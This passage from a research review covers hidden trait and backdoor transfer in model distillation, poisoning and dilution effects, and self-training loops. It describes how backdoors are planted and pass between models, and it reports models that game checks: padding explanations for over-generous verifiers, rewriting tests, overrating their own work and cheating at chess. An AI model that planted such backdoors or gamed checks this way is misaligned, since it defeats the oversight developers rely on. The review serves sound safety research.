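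Nief and colleagues found that the effect was concentrated at particular words in the prompt. They had trained their student models with Qwen's default system prompt, which contains the word "Qwen". Applying the LoRA adapter only at that word recovered most of the animal preference, while applying it everywhere except that word produced very little. This helps explain why the preference often faded when they tested the students with a different system prompt.

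The strongest evidence against the single-vector explanation comes from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). The researchers trained students of prompted and steered teachers, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Students of steered teachers clearly matched the steering vector at the layer where the researchers applied it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such match at any layer, even though they acquired the preference about as strongly or more so.

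Some of this conflict may come from differences in measurement. Hadley and Gultepe built their vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas the other study used the system prompt that had created the teacher. The two studies also took their measurements at different points in the text. These differences less easily explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to learn a vector directly from the prompted teacher's numbers. A prompted teacher may pass on something more complicated than one fixed direction.

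### Accidental links inside the model

The link between cats and particular numbers might be meaningful. For example, cats are said to have nine lives, so a teacher model that favors cats might write more nines. Or the link might be an accident of the model's weights, like the overlap between "owl" and "087" in the earlier example.

Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights and using the same noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links and create more accidental ones. With noise, the change in animal preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. The increase may be smaller in Llama partly because students of its prompted teachers already named the right animal almost every time without noise.

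The result suggests that the links are accidental, though it doesn't rule out meaningful ones. For example, noise could also make a model easier to change through training. But accidental links explain why people and other models can't find the preference by reading the numbers, and why shuffling the numbers can destroy the effect.

Students often acquire preferences close to the teacher's, as when a teacher that loved emerald made "green" more likely. Zhao and Zhong found that similar traits rose together early in training and separated later. This is compatible with accidental links if only a vector's effect on numbers is accidental. The vectors for emerald and green probably overlap because the colours are related, so a student that has learned a vector only roughly would favour both.

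Li and colleagues argue that random material carries traits well because it activates more of the network. In their test with Qwen2.5-7B, students named the teacher's favorite animal 91% of the time after training on replies to number prompts, 63% after replies to gibberish and 34% after replies to medical questions, compared with an unbiased rate of 3%. The prompts also differ in how freely the teacher can answer, which may explain part of the gap.

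### Why a different base model weakens the effect

In the two-weight example, the student's step was guaranteed to move along D because the same J appeared twice. A student with another starting point would have different sensitivities. If they were (1, −2), closing the same gap of 3 would move its weights by an amount proportional to (3, −6). The product with D would be −3, so the student would move away from the teacher while matching its output. In real models the comparison is even less meaningful, because a given weight may have a different function in each model.

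*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports an equivalent problem with steering vectors. The researchers computed vectors for ten traits in Qwen and OLMo, then tested whether each vector helped predict numbers generated by a teacher with the same trait. Each model's vectors reliably improved its predictions when the teacher was the same model. OLMo's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse, so training an OLMo student on Qwen's data should not teach it those vectors.

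The theorem guarantees that a small training step moves a student toward its teacher when the two share a start, but it doesn't rule out transfer without one. Tang and colleagues trained many students from related and unrelated models and compared them with control students whose teachers had no preference. The table shows how many students exceeded the highest control, and the typical rise in the probability of the teacher's preferred animal among those students. "Starting weights" here means the random weights before pretraining.

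| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Some results differ greatly from the medians, including a rise of 61 points between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order. Among the OLMo models, sharing pretraining text increased trait transfer slightly more than sharing starting weights did. Models that learn from the same text may develop some of the same internal links.

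Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose, even after filtering. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work that found filtered prose often keeps faint traces of the preference, which a careful reader can spot. This route is different from accidental links, and using a student from another family would not reliably block it.

### Why the effect needs so much data

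Most demonstrations use at least 10,000 lists of numbers. A smaller set may not contain enough information about the trait, or it may contain the information but have too much noise for the student to learn it. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by steering the teacher with a known vector and training the student to recover it.

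Students learned from the same lists in two ways. One group trained on the tokens the teacher had written, and the other on the teacher's full probabilities for every possible token. The first training step was almost identical in both cases and pointed in a poor direction. After many steps, students trained on full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists, which shows that the small set contained the necessary information. Students trained on written tokens still fell well short with tens of thousands of lists.

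Chen and colleagues explain this as a noisy inverse problem. Some parts of the vector have a strong effect on the numbers and others a weak one. Suppose the vector has size 1 in each of two directions, whose strengths are 1 and 0.01. The first step is proportional to (1, 0.01), so it almost ignores the weak direction. Further training restores it, but also magnifies the chance variation in which tokens the teacher happened to write. With N independent tokens, the typical error after full correction is about

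1/√(strength × N).

With 400 tokens, the error is 0.05 in the strong direction but 0.5 in the weak one, half the size of the quantity the student is learning. With 40,000 tokens, the error in the weak direction falls to 0.05. Training on full probabilities avoids this source of noise. Repeating the same lists doesn't, because they contain the same chance variation each time.

Two other results support this explanation. Chen and colleagues found that new replies to old prompts helped as much as new prompts, which suggests that students needed less noise rather than wider coverage. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 examples 40 times, and most still acquired less of the preference than from two passes through 25,800 different examples.

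In Chen and colleagues' study, the student model could change only one vector, so ordinary fine-tuning may need a different amount of data. But when Tang and colleagues had a teacher grade a student's own text with full probabilities, a few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. A small dataset therefore gives developers who distil on probabilities little assurance that traits won't transfer.

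### The dispute over training conditions

Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for every weight, while adaptive optimizers such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight separately. Another dispute is whether the effect requires the student to train a small LoRA add-on or also occurs when the student trains all its weights.

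| Study | Source of the teacher's trait | Transfer with plain SGD | Transfer with all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | Prompt | No | No |
| Nief and colleagues | Prompt | Yes | No |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steering vector | Yes | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Prompt | Yes, with 100,000 examples | Yes, with 500,000 examples |

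*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that adaptive optimizers are necessary for traits to transfer. Its researchers found that a few weights in the add-on had very large gradients, which under SGD overwhelmed the weak signal along the teacher's vector. When they used SGD with fixed step sizes taken from Adam, the preference transferred. They could not reproduce Nief and colleagues' success with plain SGD.

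Feng and colleagues' experiments largely resolve the disagreement by showing that Adam makes the effect easier to produce but is not essential to it. With the same number of training steps, a student trained with SGD acquired the preference from 100,000 different examples but not from 10,000 repeated ones, while a student trained with Adam acquired it even from the repeated examples. SGD also needed a much higher learning rate.

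The same is true of LoRA, and with enough data the size of the add-on may matter little. Amjith and colleagues trained a different model, Qwen3-VL, on 100,000 lists and found that the probability of the teacher's trait rose almost as much with a large add-on as with a small one.

It is less clear why small add-ons need so much less data. Feng and colleagues suggest that limits on training favour simple solutions, and that a general love of cats is simpler than memorising thousands of lists. In support of this, they found that penalising large weights made students with large add-ons acquire preferences they had otherwise barely picked up. If the explanation is right, complicated traits may pass best through larger add-ons, because a very small one couldn't represent them. The evidence for this is only preliminary. In a small digit classifier, transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate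 size.

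## Experiments on backdoors passed from teacher to student

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger, such as a rare word, appears in its prompt. Ordinary tests miss it because they don't contain the trigger. In most experiments, a student model does not inherit its teacher's backdoor if the trigger never appears in the student's training data. The exceptions mostly involve students that learn from the teacher's output probabilities instead of its text.

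### Why a backdoor should be hard to inherit

A perfectly hidden backdoor would not affect the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts. A tampered teacher and a clean one would produce the same training data, so a student would not learn the backdoor from it. Some researchers have proposed distillation as a way to remove backdoors.

Early results supported this view. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested six Llama 2 teachers, each with a known backdoor that makes it answer harmful requests. With the trigger present, five of the teachers gave harmful answers 10–37% of the time and the sixth 93%. The researchers then trained students with 7 billion weights to match the teachers' output probabilities on a public set of instructions, where the triggers were rare or absent. The students gave harmful answers to 0.7–5.7% of requests with the trigger and 1.3–4.3%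 without it.

However, real backdoors are not perfectly hidden, because the training that plants one can also slightly shift the teacher's answers to other prompts. Suppose a clean teacher would refuse an ordinary request 0.1% of the time, and a teacher with a refusal backdoor 0.3% of the time. In 3,000 sampled answers, the clean teacher would refuse about three times and the backdoored teacher about nine, too few for a student to learn much from. But the teacher's full probabilities would show the threefold difference on every prompt.

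### Four channels compared

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared students trained on number sequences with students trained on ordinary instructions and answers. For each kind of data, one student learned from the teacher's sampled text and another from its output probabilities. The teachers were Qwen models with 1.7 billion weights and Gemma 4B models, each with one student of the same size and one smaller student.

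Some teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse at least 98.5% of requests containing a trigger. Others had trained on questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, including the ones later used to test the students. The students' training data contained neither the backdoor examples nor the benchmark questions.

| Student's training | Refusals with trigger, average | Refusals with trigger, highest in any test | GPQA score, average |
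|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.2% | 6.0% | 26.3% |
| Number sequences, sampled text | 2.1% | 5.5% | 29.4% |
| Number sequences, output probabilities | 9.9% | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Instructions, sampled text | 1.3% | 3.0% | 31.1% |
| Instructions, output probabilities | 31.0% | 85.5% | 31.1% |

Benchmark knowledge seemed to pass through all four channels, but the backdoor did not pass through sampled text. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training changes a teacher's answers broadly, while a backdoor changes them mainly when the trigger is present.

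The GPQA gains are small for a test of 198 questions, and students of a clean teacher also gained about two points from number sequences. The evidence from ARC, another science benchmark, is stronger for the smaller Qwen student, which scored 56.3% after training on number sequences from a teacher trained on ARC, compared with 47.4% after training on a clean teacher's sequences.

The 85.5% refusal rate is close to a worst case, because it came from a trigger designed to survive distillation and a student that started from the same base model as its teacher. With the other three triggers, students that learned from output probabilities on instructions refused 21–23% of the time on average. These rates are still much higher than one would expect from De Muri and colleagues' results. This may be partly because refusing is easier to pass on than answering harmful requests. Most of De Muri and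 colleagues' teachers also had weaker backdoors.

None of Mansurov and colleagues' students repeated the teacher's refusal word for word, so the researchers used another model to recognise paraphrased refusals. Some refusals gave the trigger as the reason, for example by calling it a typo, and a developer could mistake these for ordinary input checking. But the researchers did not test the students with other odd strings, so some refusals may have been reactions to strange prompts in general rather than to the trigger. They also ran most conditions only once.

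### Skills and backdoors passed through unrelated data

*Beyond Owls* tested whether subliminal learning can pass on anything more complicated than a favourite animal. Each student started from the same base model as its teacher.

| Trait | Model size | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 35 billion | 97.6% | 44.1% | 26.6% for a student of the original model |
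| Answering in French when the prompt includes a female name | 9 billion | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% when the prompt includes a male name or no name |
| Trying to cheat in a chess game | 27 billion | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | At most 7.3% for students of teachers not steered to cheat |

The letter-counting student learned from the teacher's sampled answers to everyday instructions. The other students learned from the teacher's output probabilities for number sequences. The French backdoor also worked for female names the teacher had not seen in training (20.2%), so the student had learned a general rule.

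The strength of the effect was unpredictable. In three repetitions, the student gave French answers 15%, 17% and 39% of the time, and under another common fine-tuning set-up the rate never exceeded 1%. The researchers had also selected number sequences that were especially typical of the teacher, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do.

The backdoor also passed through sampled text, but this took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. The rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and had fallen to 8.5% by the end. This fits the earlier finding that sampled text is a noisier signal than full probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues, who used 3,000 sequences, may therefore have found no transfer through text partly because they had too little data.

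A harder test used an arbitrary numerical rule, produced by a small neural network with random weights. The student's answers explained 38% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a straight-line fit. With two other random networks, the students did slightly worse than the straight-line fit, and a student trained on sampled text learned only the answer format. A teacher can therefore pass on an entirely new skill, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that it can improve a skill the student already has.

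### When the trigger appears in the prompts

A student inherits a backdoor much more easily if some training prompts contain the trigger, but it may then be learning the backdoor from the data instead of the teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Inherited or Learned?*, using teachers of 3–4 billion weights and students of 0.5–1 billion. The backdoor produced a fixed refusal, and 150 of the 3,000 training prompts contained the trigger.

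The experiments measured selectivity, which is the refusal rate with the trigger minus the average rate with six similar strings. A model that refuses whenever it sees any odd string has a selectivity near zero. The table shows the results when the trigger was always in the same position. The students that had no teacher learned from human-written answers, with the refusal supplied as the answer to the 150 triggered prompts.

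| Student | Selectivity with backdoored teacher | Selectivity without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The Llama and Gemma students could learn the backdoor with little contribution from the teacher, so checking only the teacher would not have protected them. The Qwen student learned it only with the teacher's contribution, most of which came through the teacher's text. When the trigger's position varied, the teacher made a clear difference for Llama and Gemma, while the Qwen student learned no selective backdoor.

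The student's backdoor can also differ from the teacher's. Gemma teachers often refused wherever the trigger appeared, but their students mostly refused only where it had appeared in their own training data. A developer who tested such a student with the trigger elsewhere could wrongly conclude that the student was safe.

When Sumit and colleagues removed all triggered prompts, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in all three model families. But they counted only refusals that began with the exact planted wording, so they could have missed paraphrases like those Mansurov and colleagues found.

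On-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades the student's own attempts, may pass on backdoors more strongly than other methods. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a backdoor that made the teacher answer harmful requests. When 2% of the prompts contained the trigger, a Llama student with 3 billion weights gave harmful answers to 89% of triggered requests, compared with 57% for a student trained on the teacher's sampled text. The on-policy student also gave harmful answers more often without the trigger (16% against 7%).

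Removing harmful answers from the student's attempts did not stop the transfer, which depended on how the trigger changed the teacher's probabilities. When Fu and colleagues removed that change, the student behaved almost the same with and without the trigger. They then tested a defence that replaces the teacher's grades when rewording a suspicious part of the prompt would change them too much. This cut harmful answers to triggered requests from 89% to 15%.

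These results seem to conflict with *ErrOPD*, in which students trained with a similar objective almost never copied the teacher's error. The results may differ because a student already gives the opening words of a harmful answer some probability, which the teacher's grades can reinforce.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Poisoned data are training examples that someone has altered to plant a behaviour. Mixing them with a lot of clean data does not necessarily make them harmless. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up only 0.00016% of the training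 tokens.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In their main experiment, a teacher instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 number sequences in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The sequences contained no German, and a student trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 sequences that the original model had written for other users. A new student trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned someone else.

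The table shows how often each model displayed the planted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering in German | Gemma-3-4B | 0% | 98.7% |
| Writing like a 19th-century person | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
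| Misreading a handwritten digit | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Extra training does not explain the German result. Training Qwen on the poisoned sequences alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned sequences produced at most 4% German. The misalignment result is the most worrying, though the smallest. Poisoned examples of reward hacking made up only 20% of the mixed dataset in that experiment. Without the trigger, the student gave misaligned answers about as often as the original model, so an ordinary test would have missed the change.

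Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly attributes German to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean sequences show that the task alone does not go with German, which leaves the name. The share of the teacher's trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

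L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)),

where P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated examples leaves it at 3%.

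The experiments broadly fit this pattern. Replacing the clean number sequences with general instructions reduced German answers to zero, as did removing the names from the data. But the formula can't explain why Gemma learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned sequences without any clean data.

Diluting harmful training data can also hide the misalignment that data causes. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to at most about 2% of standard questions. But when the prompt asked for answers in a code format, models trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1. More harmless data reduced these rates, but it reduced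 the rate on standard questions far more.

Dilution sometimes works. Clarke and colleagues cite Schrodi and colleagues' finding that subliminal learning nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. But a developer can't assume that clean data will help, or that a batch that did no harm in a separate test will be harmless in the full mixture. Some poisoned data can also survive filtering, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer*.

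The same effect could arise by accident when a developer combines data from several specialised teachers. If the mathematics teacher had an unwanted trait, data from the other teachers could lead the student to show that trait only in mathematics. Clarke and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

### How closely the experiments match real distillation

As in most teacher-student experiments, researchers deliberately planted the trait or poisoned the data. Nobody has shown a backdoor passing by accident between commercial models. Most students had 8 billion weights or fewer, though the larger models in *Beyond Owls* show that hidden transfer is not limited to very small ones.

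The risk also depends on whether a company has access to the teacher's output probabilities. A company that trains on a competitor's answers usually gets only sampled text, which in the experiments passed on little or nothing of the backdoor unless the prompts contained the trigger or the dataset was enormous. A company that distils its own models, or a model whose weights it has downloaded, can use the full probabilities. The risk is probably greatest when the downloaded model comes from an untrusted source and the training prompts come from places where an attacker could insert the trigger.

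## Experiments on self-improvement without an outside check

A model can produce its own training signal by attempting tasks, scoring or selecting its own answers, and training on the ones it keeps. This avoids the expense of obtaining correct answers, and it often raises accuracy at first. It can also make the model's mistakes more frequent, and in some long runs it has led models to give the same answer to almost every question.

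### The generation-verification gap

Selecting answers helps only if the model can tell good ones from bad. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this ability with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers a model selects minus the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 40 right and 20 wrong, so 67% of the selected answers are right, compared with 50% before selection, a gap of 17 points. If it accepted 60% of both kinds, half of the selected answers would still be right and the gap would be zero.

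For selection to help, the model only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. This is a weaker requirement than the loose version, that judging has to be more reliable than generating. If a model that answers 90% of questions correctly judged its answers as in the example, only 78% of its verdicts would be correct, but 95% of the answers it selected would be right.

The gap depends on the task and the model. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, but the gap stayed below one percentage point at every model size. A model that hasn't learned a fact probably can't recognise it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest model solved 9%, but 26% of the solutions it selected were right. Qwen-2 models with 7 billion weights or fewer had almost no gap on these puzzles, even though checking a finished grid is simple.

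When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. A model with 7 billion weights became more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts. It had apparently stopped finding some correct solutions that it used to find only rarely.

### Revising answers without feedback

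In self-correction, a model reviews its own answer and decides whether to replace it, which tests its judgment without changing its weights. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the model from revising anything it had got right, accuracy rose to 89.7%. Some of that gain probably came from extra guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice.

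Newer models do better, but results are still mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models. Revising their own answers lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

Revision can introduce more errors when a model is strong because more of its initial answers are right. On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. But 89% of its initial answers were right, so it corrected 122 answers and made 159 wrong.

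Revision works best when a model can check an answer step by step. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Revising its answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning test, it spoiled slightly more answers than it corrected. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models checked their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so.

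Models also tend to overrate their own work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, call this self-bias and measure it as the model's score for its own output minus the true score. They had GPT-4 translate from Yoruba into English and then revise each translation ten times, accepting a revision only if GPT-4 scored it higher. A human rater scored 50 of the translations on a scale from −25 to 0. GPT-4 overrated its first versions by 8.1 points on average and its final versions by 14.6, while the rater found no measurable improvement.

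In one example, GPT-4 translated "4-month-old mice" as "four rats". Its revisions changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but left "four rats" unchanged. The score GPT-4 gave its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after the revisions. Part of this growth in bias may come from the rule of keeping only revisions that score higher. Even an unbiased judge makes random errors, so this rule favours revisions that the judge has overrated by chance.

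### Training on majority votes

Instead of asking a model to judge its answers, a developer can have it answer each question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. With 15 independent samples, the wrong answer wins if it appears at least eight times. The standard formula, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), adds up the chances of each winning count:

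probability that the wrong answer wins = Σ C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15−k), for k from 8 to 15.

Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 15. The result is about 79%. If the next model learned to give each answer as often as that answer wins the vote, it would be wrong about 79% of the time, and another round would raise that to more than 99%. If the rates were reversed, the right answer's share would grow in the same way.

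*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning on a single question. Rewarding the most common answer drives its probability to 1, whether or not it is right.

Average accuracy can still rise. Suppose a model answers 70 questions correctly 60% of the time and another 30 correctly 40% of the time, giving the same wrong answer to each of those 30 whenever it misses. Its average accuracy is 54%. If the model came to give only its majority answer to each question, accuracy would rise to 70%, but it would no longer answer any of the other 30 questions correctly.

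Mistakes do less harm when they are scattered across different wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will usually be the most common one in a set of samples.

Real training also differs from this example because every question changes the same weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from other questions in the batch. Updates from wrong votes on different questions pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while useful updates shared a direction. In five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed the same way as the update from correct answers, within measurement error.

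They then corrupted about 20% of the correct rewards. Random errors left the direction of the update intact. When they chose which rewards to corrupt based on response length, the update's cosine similarity to the correct update fell to 0.29. A misconception that affects many questions is therefore more dangerous than a larger number of unrelated mistakes.

Even so, training on correct answers produced a better model. After 20 training steps, the model trained without them gave the right majority answer on 77.2% of a set of test problems, up from 74.7% before training. A model trained on correct answers reached 84.5%.

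### Collapse in longer runs

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for hundreds of steps on the majority vote among 32 of its own answers to each problem. The model's accuracy on new competition problems peaked at about twice its original level. On two of the three training sets, this peak roughly matched the accuracy from training on correct answers.

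On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed. The model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. Its reward rose sharply as accuracy fell, because a model that always gives the same answer is always consistent with itself. A model trained on correct answers kept improving past this point.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority votes initially helped only models specialised in mathematics. A general model trained on science questions improved, then collapsed after 500 steps. A small Llama model also benefited once the researchers fine-tuned it on detailed worked reasoning. This method's success in Qwen models may not be typical, since Wilson and colleagues note that those models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

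Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to prevent collapse. Stopping training at peak performance works, but the developer needs some problems with known answers to find the peak. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and the developer could identify those problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed. Taking the votes from the original model instead of the one being trained kept training stable and performed about as well.

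Wilson and colleagues judged that last method less favourably, finding that votes from the original model provided much less of the useful update. Their runs were far shorter, so they tested how efficiently the model learned but not whether it would eventually collapse.

### When a teacher rewards repetitive text

Adding a teacher model does not necessarily provide an outside check, because on-policy distillation grades the student by the probability the teacher assigns to the student's words, not by whether the answer is right.

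In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B to teach mathematics to a smaller base model, with answers limited to 8,192 tokens. The smaller model became somewhat more accurate, but almost all its answers reached the limit.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
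| Student before distillation | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after distillation | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher rarely wrote long, repetitive answers itself, but it gave them high grades when the student wrote them, even before training began. This may be because repetition is easy to predict. Once a sentence has appeared five times in a row, a sixth is likely. The training loss settled as smoothly as in a successful run, so it did not reveal the problem.

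When the researchers ignored answers that reached the length limit, average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. Fine-tuning the student on worked examples before distillation raised accuracy to 16.4%, partly because that student started out better.

Distillation with a different teacher and student raised the student's accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1% without severe repetition. The teacher's developers had made it by applying reinforcement learning to the student's own initial weights. However, Cui and colleagues found no problem that the trained student could solve and the original could not, given enough attempts. The teacher had made the student more likely to produce solutions it could already find, as self-training does. These experiments covered only mathematics and students with fewer than 2 billion weights.

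### Over-generous verifiers

A verifier can be separate from the model and still reward the wrong thing. The damage is usually hard to measure because nobody knows the true score of every answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) designed a task where it can be measured. Simple programs allowed or blocked an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A model with 4 billion weights had to explain each decision by naming the features that determined it. The researchers could compute the correct explanation for every case.

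They trained copies of the model with different verifiers. The true score before training was 0.731 out of 1.

| What the verifier rewards | Verifier's final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the relevant features and no others | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Naming enough features to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Naming relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
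| Stating the correct decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two verifiers that ignored extra features. If three features determine a decision and the model names eight, including those three, these verifiers give full marks, while the exact score is only about 0.55. With the verifier that checked only the decision, nearly every attempt earned full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps.

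The test set had only 96 cases. Training with the verifier that required enough features produced a lower true score than exact training in all ten repeat runs, but the size of the loss varied. Some imperfect verifiers, including a language model used as a judge, did no harm.

Developers can check for this problem before training by giving a verifier pairs of explanations whose true scores they know. The verifier that required enough features ranked the worse explanation higher in about 21% of pairs. The verifier that checked only the decision did no better than chance.

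### Loops with an outside check

Self-improvement is safer when something other than a model's opinion determines which answers are accepted. For example, a program can test code, and the rules of chess determine who won a game. Shafayat and colleagues describe a system by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which a model invents coding problems and trains on its solutions, which another program checks by running the code.

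Outside feedback also helps models revise their output. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares studies of arithmetic, common sense, planning and code. Self-correction alone had mixed and often negative results, while outside or stronger feedback improved performance in every comparison. In one programming test, GPT-4 repaired 33.3% of programs using its own feedback and 52.6% using feedback from people.

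Proof checkers are among the strictest outside checks. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks whether each step follows from the previous ones. The program rejects invalid proofs, however persuasive they are, so a model can train on the accepted proofs without anyone reading them.

A proof checker can't confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, no positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³, but if someone leaves out "positive" when formalising this theorem, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and the checker will correctly accept a one-line disproof. A model rewarded for any accepted proof or disproof could learn to look for such slips. A person who understands the problem therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, and judge whether the result is new or useful.

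Software tests leave more room for error because they try only some possible inputs. A 2026 study by Rajan, cited by Arunkumar and colleagues, found that 28.5% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, accept an incorrect solution. The model must also be unable to alter the check. In the arithmetic puzzle experiment, the students learned to rewrite the test.

Checking only the final answer can reward bad reasoning. Rahman and colleagues found that a Llama model quickly reached perfect scores on a small set of training problems but often gave reasoning that didn't support its correct answers. It improved less on new problems than Qwen models did.

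A check for correctness can also miss unwanted traits, such as the sycophancy that OLMo kept through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

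## Evidence on models that write their successors' alignment data

Developers used to rely on people to judge whether an answer was fair, honest or suitably cautious, because no proof checker can decide this. Now models often write and grade the examples that teach values to newer models. A single round of such training can remove a known fault, but it is much harder to say whether small faults build up over many rounds.

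### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote about ten principles, which they called a constitution, and had models apply them in two stages:

1. **Critique and revision.** An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, usually several times. A pretrained model learns from the final versions.
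2. **AI preference labels.** The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers mixed these choices with human judgments of helpfulness and trained a preference model to predict them. Its scores became the reward in reinforcement learning.

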